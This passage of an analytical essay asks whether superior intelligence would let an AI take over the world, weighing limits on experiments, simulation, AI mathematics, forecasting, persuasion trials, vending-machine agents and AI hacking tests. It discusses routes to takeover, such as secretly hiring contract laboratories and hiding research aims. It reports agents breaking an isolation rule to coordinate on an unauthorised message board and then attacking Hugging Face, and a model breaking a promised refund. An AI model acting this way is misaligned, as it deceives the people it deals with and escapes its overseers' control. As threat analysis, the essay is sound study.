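*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people often have everything they need for an invention except the idea. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first known flight was in 1783. Around 100 BC, somebody built the Antikythera mechanism, a device with about 30 bronze gears that displayed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. No known device matched its complexity for another 1,400 years. A superintelligence might think of many more inventions that we already have the materials to make.

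The balloon is a good example of a missing idea, but the Montgolfier brothers also relied on experiments to get it right. They began with small models, and sent up a sheep, a duck and a cockerel before any people. We also remember the balloon because it worked, while the ancients could have built countless other devices that would have seemed just as promising and then failed. A thinker in 100 BC couldn't always have told which ones would work.

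*Think Twice* also cites a study in which half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon of only 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits, and suggests that scientific breakthroughs might similarly need less information than we expect. But the participants already knew Napoleon's face from other pictures, and 168 bits could not have taught them a face they had never seen.

The essay's best historical evidence is the Second World War. It estimates that invention ran three or four times faster during the war than before. Cells and metals behaved as they always had, so the speedup must have come from extra money, people and effort, which an AI could supply by acquiring resources and copying itself. The estimate is admittedly subjective and may be too high. The essay's examples include radar and jet aircraft, but Britain had working radar stations and Germany had flown a jet before the war began.

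### What limits a very intelligent researcher

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows the economic concept of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei applies the concept to intelligence by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

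He lists five things that can hold back progress even when intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals, machines and people all take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, already have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is that some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. The fourth is the limits people impose through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The fifth is the laws of physics, which limit, for example, how fast anything can travel.

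Amodei expects intelligence to work around most of these limits over time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator, or help improve the system of clinical trials. Only the laws of physics are absolute. Research would therefore begin slowly and speed up as the AI removed obstacles.

He is especially hopeful about new tools for biology. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring or changing living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. A small number of people make most of them, which suggests that they depend on skill, and many "could have been made" years earlier.

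One of Amodei's examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists adapted from bacteria's defences against viruses. He writes that people had known of the natural system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He leaves out what they learned in between. The researchers who first noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 didn't know what the repeats were for. In the early 2000s Francisco Mojica searched DNA databases, found that the stretches between the repeats matched viruses, and inferred that CRISPR was an immune system. He needed only thought and existing data, but the databases had been tiny in 1987. Other scientists then confirmed his idea with experiments on yoghurt bacteria, and turning CRISPR into an editing tool took several more years. A better mind would probably have saved many of the 25 years, but not all of them.

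Amodei describes an AI with good aims, which would respect the rules for clinical trials. A hostile AI could ignore them, but it would have to hide the purpose of its research, a restriction that Amodei doesn't list.

### How much faster a project can go

Suppose thinking takes a fraction p of a project's time and an AI makes it s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project speeds up by a factor of:

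1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Take a ten-year project with eight years of thinking and two years of experiments, so that p is 0.8. Even if thinking becomes instantaneous, the two years of experiments remain, so the project can run at most five times faster. *Think Twice* describes minds that run ten million times faster than ours and calls it absurd to suppose that this would have a negligible effect on science. In the ten-year project the effect would be large, but almost all of it would come from the first thousandfold increase, which makes the project 4.98 times faster.

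The limit depends heavily on p, and nobody knows its value for the technologies in takeover stories. If thinking took only 20% of the time, the limit would be 1.25. The calculation also assumes that the AI would run the same experiments as people, which defenders of the sufficiency claim reject. According to *Think Twice*, an AI could choose better experiments, run them faster, run many at once and learn more from each, so it might learn from ten experiments what a lesser mind would learn from a thousand.

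Good experimental design can save years of testing. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing the compounds one after another could take almost 20 years. Instead, you can number them from 0 to 1,023, write each number as ten binary digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If only mixtures 1, 4 and 10 kill the bacterium, the effective compound is the one whose number has 1s in exactly those places.

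Ten tests run in the same week are enough. But the method can fail if two compounds work or if compounds in a mixture interfere with one another, and no design gives the answer in less than a week. Understanding AI similarly argues that smarter people can design better experiments, but the results still regularly surprise even the smartest.

Laboratories already run many tests at once. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and raises the possibility of warehouses full of such machines. It also suggests making experiments smaller, for example by dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of one millimetre takes about 0.014 seconds, compared with about 3.4 seconds from the 56-metre tower. But shrinking an experiment doesn't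 always speed it up, because many human cells take about a day to divide whatever the size of their dish.

Suppose the two years of experiments in the ten-year project were eight experiments of three months each. If the AI finds that it can do without four of them, the project takes one year, which is ten times faster than before. If it can also run the remaining four in two pairs, the project takes six months, which is 20 times faster. The limit then depends on the longest chain of experiments that each need the previous result. Even a single three-month experiment would limit the speed-up to 40 times. A speed-up that large would strongly support the weak version of the sufficiency claim, but other people would still have three months to notice the project.

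Someone also has to do the physical work of experiments. Amodei expects an AI to control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist directs graduate students. One reader of *Machines of Loving Grace* replied that human-like robots would speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people, and that nanotechnology would remove the bottleneck. Robots would help most where people cause the delay, by sleeping or handling one sample at a time, but they wouldn't make a tumour grow faster, and nanotechnology can't speed up the experiments needed to invent it.

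An AI working in secret could hire contract laboratories, as small biotechnology companies do. Each laboratory might see only a harmless-looking part of the project. The AI would still leave a trail of orders and payments, and splitting up the work would make it harder to find out why something failed.

A commenter on *Think Twice* predicted that as civilization speeds up, its slowest parts will hold it back, and gave the Large Hadron Collider as an example. Such bottlenecks matter less for a takeover than for science as a whole, because an AI trying to win can avoid particle physics and choose whichever weapon needs the fewest slow experiments.

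### When a simulation can replace an experiment

An AI can sometimes avoid the wait by experimenting in a computer simulation, a possibility Timothy B. Lee considers in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* (Understanding AI). OpenAI trained a program in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, and the skill carried over to a real hand, although it failed most of its attempts at the hardest scrambles. The simulation didn't have to be exact, because OpenAI randomly varied things like friction and the size of the cube, and the program learned to cope with a range of conditions that included the real ones. This method works only if the programmers vary the right things.

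Lee's harder example is the self-driving car company Waymo. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, yet it still had trouble following directions from police officers. To accurately simulate an officer directing traffic, Waymo would have to simulate his brain as well as his body. Waymo has improved since Lee wrote and now carries passengers on freeways. But it has also driven many more real miles, so its progress doesn't show that simulation alone would have been enough.

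Lee also discusses rockets, whose physics engineers understand much better than they understand how police officers behave. A rocket can fail because its fuel sloshes in the tank or because someone ordered a part that can't withstand the heat. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to decide what to leave out. Lee argues that if they understood a possible failure well enough to include it in the simulation, they could design the rocket to avoid it. This goes a little too far, because a simulation that treats the fuel as a liquid will show it sloshing even if no engineer had thought of that. But a simulation that assumes every weld is perfect won't reveal a bad one.

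In his 2017 essay, Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that people have to test the simulation at the real thing's speed. Leaving things out can be harmless. Astronomers ignore nearly everything about the planets except their masses and movements, and still predict eclipses centuries ahead. They know they can ignore the rest because they have checked many predictions against the sky.

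Nuclear weapons engineers also have good reason to trust their simulations. The United States has maintained its weapons without test explosions since 1992, partly by using supercomputers, but it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and could check its software against the results. If its scientists had simulated the Castle Bravo test beforehand, they would probably have left out the lithium reaction that they misjudged.

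AlphaFold 2 depended on measurements in a different way. Physicists have known the basic laws governing a protein's atoms for about a century, but calculating how all the atoms move as a protein folds takes far too much computing for most proteins. AlphaFold 2 skips that calculation because it learned from measured structures. Biologists had been collecting these in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and many took months or years to determine. DeepMind then used AlphaFold to predict more than 200 million other structures.

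Computers can predict protein shapes quickly, as in the story Kelly mocked, and doing so didn't take a superintelligence. But the quick predictions came after half a century of slow measurement. A biologist who knows a protein's shape still has to find out what the protein does in a living cell. Amodei, who used to measure proteins himself, complains that even huge sets of protein data often don't show which cells the proteins were in, or where in the cell.

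### Proofs without a laboratory

In mathematics, an AI can get feedback by checking proofs, which requires no laboratory. So if the strong version of the sufficiency claim is true in any field, it should be true in mathematics.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

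Checking the results has been slower. You can check the solution to an equation by substituting it, but *FrontierMath Erdos* points out that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement. An expert has to read the whole proof, or somebody has to translate it into a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the results.

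OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). OpenAI also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of those without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show how often the model succeeds.

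Even a Lean proof leaves something for people to check. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Mint reports that the model needed about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the proof in the paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

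Some proofs are also very hard to understand. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as saying that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture has removed technical difficulties from his own work, but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands it. The summary also relays a newspaper report that researchers have verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic announced in November after working with the company's Claude model. If that report is right, AI has helped to settle, without physical experiments, a question that mathematicians had worked on for 167 years.

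These results are the best evidence so far for the strong version, and they are also cheap. OpenAI had published ten earlier results with Lean proofs, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's usual prices.

Most of this mathematics wouldn't help anyone take over the world. Codebreaking might be an exception, because the encryption that protects most bank transfers and messages depends on certain mathematical problems being slow to solve. An AI that found a fast method could test it on its own computer and start reading other people's messages. In October OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long some problems must take to solve. A disproof wouldn't break any code by itself, but a discovery about computation could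 be used as a weapon without the long wait that a new virus or material requires.

### Enzymes and laboratory benches

The recent evidence from biology is less clear. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system (enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions). The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude's contribution depended on years of other people's research. To find out how much Claude could have discovered without that research, someone would have to give the same model only the data that existed before the group began.

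Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), tested whether language models help beginners with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. On the main measure, completion of the whole series, 5.2% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

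Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The models' true effect on the completion rate could plausibly be anything from a decrease of ten percentage points to an increase of seven, so they might have doubled the rate. By the formula from the election example, detecting a doubling would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though this could also be chance.

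The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. These might give clearer instructions or recognise a mistake from a photograph of the bench. The trial also can't show what an AI could achieve by directing trained technicians, who already know how to keep cells alive.

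## AI systems tested on the real world

Besides having scientific knowledge, an AI trying to take control would have to foresee events, win people over, earn money and break into other people's computers. Researchers have tested AI systems on all four tasks, using real events and people or close imitations of them. The tests differ greatly in how soon a system learns whether it has succeeded.

### How far ahead people can forecast

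Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, defines as:

(f − o)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a minister will resign by June. The score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if she resigns, and 0.64 if she stays. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

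The psychologist Philip Tetlock's early research found that political specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader. Their accuracy also fell as they forecast further ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock's later remark that it "declined toward chance five years out". But *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects the common reading that he showed political experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

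The 2024 paper reports an exception. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists had an average error score of 0.034 when predicting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. Specialists did about as well as the others at predicting changes to national borders (0.097 and 0.092), and errors in those forecasts grew 2.5 times as fast with each extra year as they did for nuclear weapons.

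These scores look good partly because most of the events never happened. Someone who gave every country no chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years would have scored about 0.12. The study was also small, with 15 specialists on nuclear weapons, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Still, it suggests a strategist could plan much further ahead on some subjects than on others.

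Some people also forecast much better than others. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which people answered hundreds of questions about what would happen in world politics over the following months. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and called its best 2% of volunteers superforecasters. According to AI Impacts, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary volunteers predicted events 100 days away. The project's combined forecasts beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%.

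Good thinking can therefore make up for a lack of secret information, at least over a few months. But the volunteers also followed the news and revised their forecasts, rather than working from a fixed set of data. According to AI Impacts, the number of predictions a person made on the same question was a better sign of accuracy than either intelligence or subject knowledge.

### AI forecasters

ForecastBench draws its questions from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). That is roughly the difference between someone who is always 89% sure and someone who is always 91% sure, if both are right as often as they expect. The institute projected that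 AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

In July 2026, slightly earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

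*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. The institute acknowledges that its baseline is getting old and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

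Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. The test shows them the current price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found none that clearly beat the price they were given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either. On these questions, a tie between AI systems and superforecasters may only mean that both did about as well as the market. Forecasts no better than a public price give a strategist no advantage over opponents who can look up the same price.

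The forecasting site Metaculus recruits people for each tournament, which keeps its human baseline current. In spring 2026, a team of ten of its Pro forecasters and a team of the leading bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the people's forecasts from the bots. On a scale where zero is a tie, the bot team scored −1.25, with a plausible range from −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten people still individually outscored every bot.

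On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. The Cup's forecasts extend only four months ahead, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

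Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. The forecaster who wrote it works with the AI forecasting company Preseen and thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This fits the weak version of the sufficiency claim better than the strong one, because the system does well by collecting more evidence rather than by drawing more from the same evidence.

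AI forecasters also have a source of feedback that people lack. A person who remembers how an election ended can't honestly forecast it again, but developers can give an AI only the information available before the election, score its forecast, change its instructions and repeat. They get feedback in minutes instead of months, provided that the AI has no information about the result. This method doesn't help with situations that have no precedent. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that this summer the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems this year, not long before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement.

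A planner has to know what would happen if it acted, and Astral Codex Ten explains why this differs from forecasting what will happen. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that a bad economy is more likely in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The reason may be that the economy is already bad and this helps the Democrats win, so the forecast doesn't show whether electing them would harm the economy.

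About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" than on ordinary ones. Its researchers now plan to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, where they can load a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of AI persuasion so far. It covers almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

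In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The team compared the changes with those of people who had chatted about something non-political:

| Persuader | Extra agreement, in points |
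|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI's estimated effect was larger than that of any debater or other participant in the study, and 4.0 points above the best individual's.

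This result bears on Grace's doubt about how far anything could surpass the cleverest people. The human persuaders in each group were about equally persuasive, so nobody could have guessed from their range how much better a persuader could be. But the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters.

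The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at its normal speed and length, and about 12 when these were constrained. The number of claims predicted persuasion well across both people and AI, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Much of the AI's lead might disappear in a spoken conversation, where it can't deliver 300 words at once.

Feedback did little to make the human debaters more persuasive. At first, nobody had told them how persuasive they had been. The team then gave 43 of them two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

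The AI got no such coaching either, but the researchers had told it to persuade by providing information, the most effective strategy in earlier experiments. So it was using the results of many previous conversations, which other people had collected and analysed.

In the fourth experiment, the team gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

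The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants' donations from a new £1 bonus showed no lasting effect of either AI or human persuasion.

### From persuading people to steering institutions

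Small lasting effects can still matter in an election if an AI can reach enough voters. If it talked with a million people for 14 minutes each, and we generously assume that 1.9 points of agreement means 1.9 extra votes per hundred people, it would gain 19,000 votes. A human campaign would need nearly 120 full-time workers for a year to hold that many conversations, while an AI could hold them in parallel. But the study's participants were paid volunteers, and most voters would not talk to a stranger for 14 minutes. The other party could also use an AI.

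Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Institutions make most decisions through a few people with defined powers, so the effect of better persuasion depends on the decision rules. If a human persuader talks separately to nine hostile board members and has an independent 30% chance of winning over each one, the chance of getting a majority is about 10%. At the AI's rate of 48%, it is about 45%. If the plan needs approval from three particular officials, the chance rises only from about 3% to 11%.

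Real board members talk to one another, ask lawyers, and have more at stake than survey participants. They also tend to listen to people they know, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested only persuasion by strangers. An AI that became a trusted adviser over several years would have an advantage that these experiments didn't measure, but it would have to be right often enough to keep that role.

The argument is stronger for goals that require persuading only one person. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario needs one technician to mix the proteins, and if it can approach many, it may find one who agrees even if most refuse. However, anyone who refuses could report the request.

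### Running a shop

Good forecasts can make money. Hindustan Times reports that an AI built by FutureSearch had earned 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, though, and on a site with many customers, a few will make enormous gains by luck alone.

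Running a business involves more varied tasks. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model manages a simulated vending machine, which includes finding suppliers, ordering products and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run. In its shortest run, it couldn't stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist, and emailed imaginary executives to announce that the business was closing. The simulation kept charging fees, and the model sent more emails to complain about them.

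Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. The model starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year, dealing with suppliers who may overcharge it or deliver late. At the launch, Gemini 3 Pro led with an average final balance of about $5,500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 4.6 also promised a refund to a simulated customer, who couldn't complain to a regulator, and then decided not to pay it.

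Real customers were harder to handle. In Project Vend, an experiment in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into discounts and persuaded it to stock metal cubes, which it sold below cost. It also turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks it could have bought for $15. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

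The shop's sales and losses gave the AI feedback every day. When an employee questioned the discounts, the AI agreed and announced that it would end them, but it was offering them again within days. Like the Civilization agents that had a tool for checking on their rivals, it didn't consistently use the information available to it.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported a second phase that used newer models. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. But Anthropic had also given the AI better records of its costs and required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from more capable models. When The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI to give away nearly everything, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in the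 red.

A recent simulation suggests that agents have problems besides gullibility. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents supply a network of vending machines from a shared warehouse and pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a rule-based stock-control program. Such programs typically reorder a product when its stock falls below a set level. An agent could write one itself and then concentrate on the unusual cases.

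### Breaking into computers

AI systems have advanced especially quickly at computer intrusion. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

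A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this big would arise by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version probably was better, because it also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished that network before.

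A small gain in reliability can produce a jump like this. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attack, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to complete 30% of its attacks, and at 98.4% to complete 60%. The compounding that Barak and Edelman described makes unreliable agents likely to fail at long tasks, but it also means that an agent can go from rarely finishing such tasks to usually finishing them without a dramatic change in skill.

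The weak version of the sufficiency claim fits computer intrusion unusually well. A computer responds at once, so an attacker soon learns whether an attempt worked, and trying again takes little effort. An attacker can also practise on its own copy of the target's software, where nobody will notice a failure. In many respects the copy behaves exactly like the original, which is not true of any simulation of a general or a police officer.

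AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks and expects that a larger budget would have improved the results. With more tokens, a system can try more actions and get more feedback, as well as think more.

But the simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models began with access to them. The models also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Suppose each attempt on a real network has a 30% chance of success, and the attacker keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets caught. If each failure carries a 5% risk of exposure, the attacker succeeds about 90% of the time. If the risk is 50%, that falls to about 46%. Defenders who are better at detecting failed attempts can therefore greatly reduce an attacker's chances, even if each attempt is as likely to succeed as before.

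An attacker willing to rob any company can also move on to an easier target, but a plan to take over the world might require getting into a few particular networks, which could be among the best defended.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities, the agents attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

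METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. They weren't trying to take over anything, but they did make contact with one another, which their developer had tried to prevent, and used that contact in an attack on an outside company. Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of AI workers assumes that the copies could coordinate without permission. The incident is some evidence that they could, at least for a few days and on a task they had all been given.

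People then detected and contained the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. It later paused some of its training for two weeks. Investigators also had a detailed record of what the agents had done, because the agents had written thousands of messages.

The timing is less reassuring, because OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. A system that planned to copy itself elsewhere might need less time than that. It might also try harder to avoid notice, and people can't judge from an incident they discovered how many others they would miss.

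### Where capability and feedback go together

Over the past year, AI systems improved sharply at forecasting and computer intrusion, two tasks for which developers can produce feedback in large amounts. A program can check whether an attack reached its target, and forecasts can be tested on past questions whose answers are known. A real shop also gives prompt feedback, but only about itself, and its owner can't repeat the same day with different prices. Simulated shops remove that limit, but most of the agents in AutoVend still lost to a simple program, so quick feedback doesn't guarantee good performance.

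Persuasion doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, because AI was better at changing opinions within minutes than people who had received far more direct feedback. Nobody has shown that AI can use feedback to produce a change in opinion that lasts for years, and testing this would take years.

Whether the AI faces opposition may explain the differences better than feedback does. In the persuasion experiments, nobody argued the other side. The ministers and voters in forecasting questions generally don't change their plans to prove a bot wrong, and AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. Project Vend's customers tried to exploit the AI, and it did badly. However, the models in that shop were much older than those that have since won forecasting contests and completed AISI's networks. A fair comparison would put the newest models against people who are trying to stop them. AISI is now adding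 active defences to its simulated networks.

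## Human intelligence and power in history

Nobody can run an experiment that pits a superintelligence against people trying to stop it, so both sides look to history for contests between minds of unequal ability. Defenders of the sufficiency claim point out that humans dominate every other animal. Critics reply that the most intelligent people rarely dominate others.

### Humans and other animals

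Bostrom's comparison with gorillas is the best-known version of the first argument. If our intelligence explains our power over gorillas, a much greater intelligence might have the same power over us.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) disputes the explanation in *The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture on his book of that name. He argues that individuals aren't especially good at solving unfamiliar problems, and that we owe our success to knowledge that communities built up over many generations and that each of us learns from others. His evidence includes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well.

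In 1861, after crossing Australia, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper's Creek, in the centre of the continent. They couldn't hunt or fish well enough to live, so they made bread from nardoo, a fern they had seen Aboriginal people eating. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* explains that nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha, who lived there, roasted the spores, mixed the flour with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the food less toxic. Burke and Wills didn't know the whole method and starved even though they ate their fill of nardoo. King turned to the Yandruwandha, who kept him alive until a rescue party came.

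Holmes (2016), in an article also called *The Secret of Our Success*, describes a similar disaster in the Arctic. Sir John Franklin sailed in 1845 with two well-equipped ships, and three years later his last men were starving near a bay whose Inuit name means "lots of fat". Bayne (2020), in *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died*, compares Franklin with John Ross, who spent four winters in the region from 1829 and brought nearly all his crew home. Ross's men were no cleverer than Franklin's, but they got food from the Inuit and learned from them. Ross also had only 23 men to feed, while Franklin had 129.

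These cases count against the strong version of the sufficiency claim, because able people with strong reasons to try couldn't work out what they needed in time. But they don't show that reasoning contributed little to the local methods. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) argues that if a smart Inuit could have reasoned out the methods, smart explorers should have been able to as well. But the explorers had only a few months or years and were often ill, while the Inuit had centuries in which many clever people could each have added a step.

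Understanding can also replace a lot of trial and error. Henrich told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), that when cassava reached Africa from South America, people ate it without the full treatment that removes its cyanide. The poison builds up slowly, so families may take generations to discover which recipe is safe, while a chemist can measure the cyanide in an afternoon.

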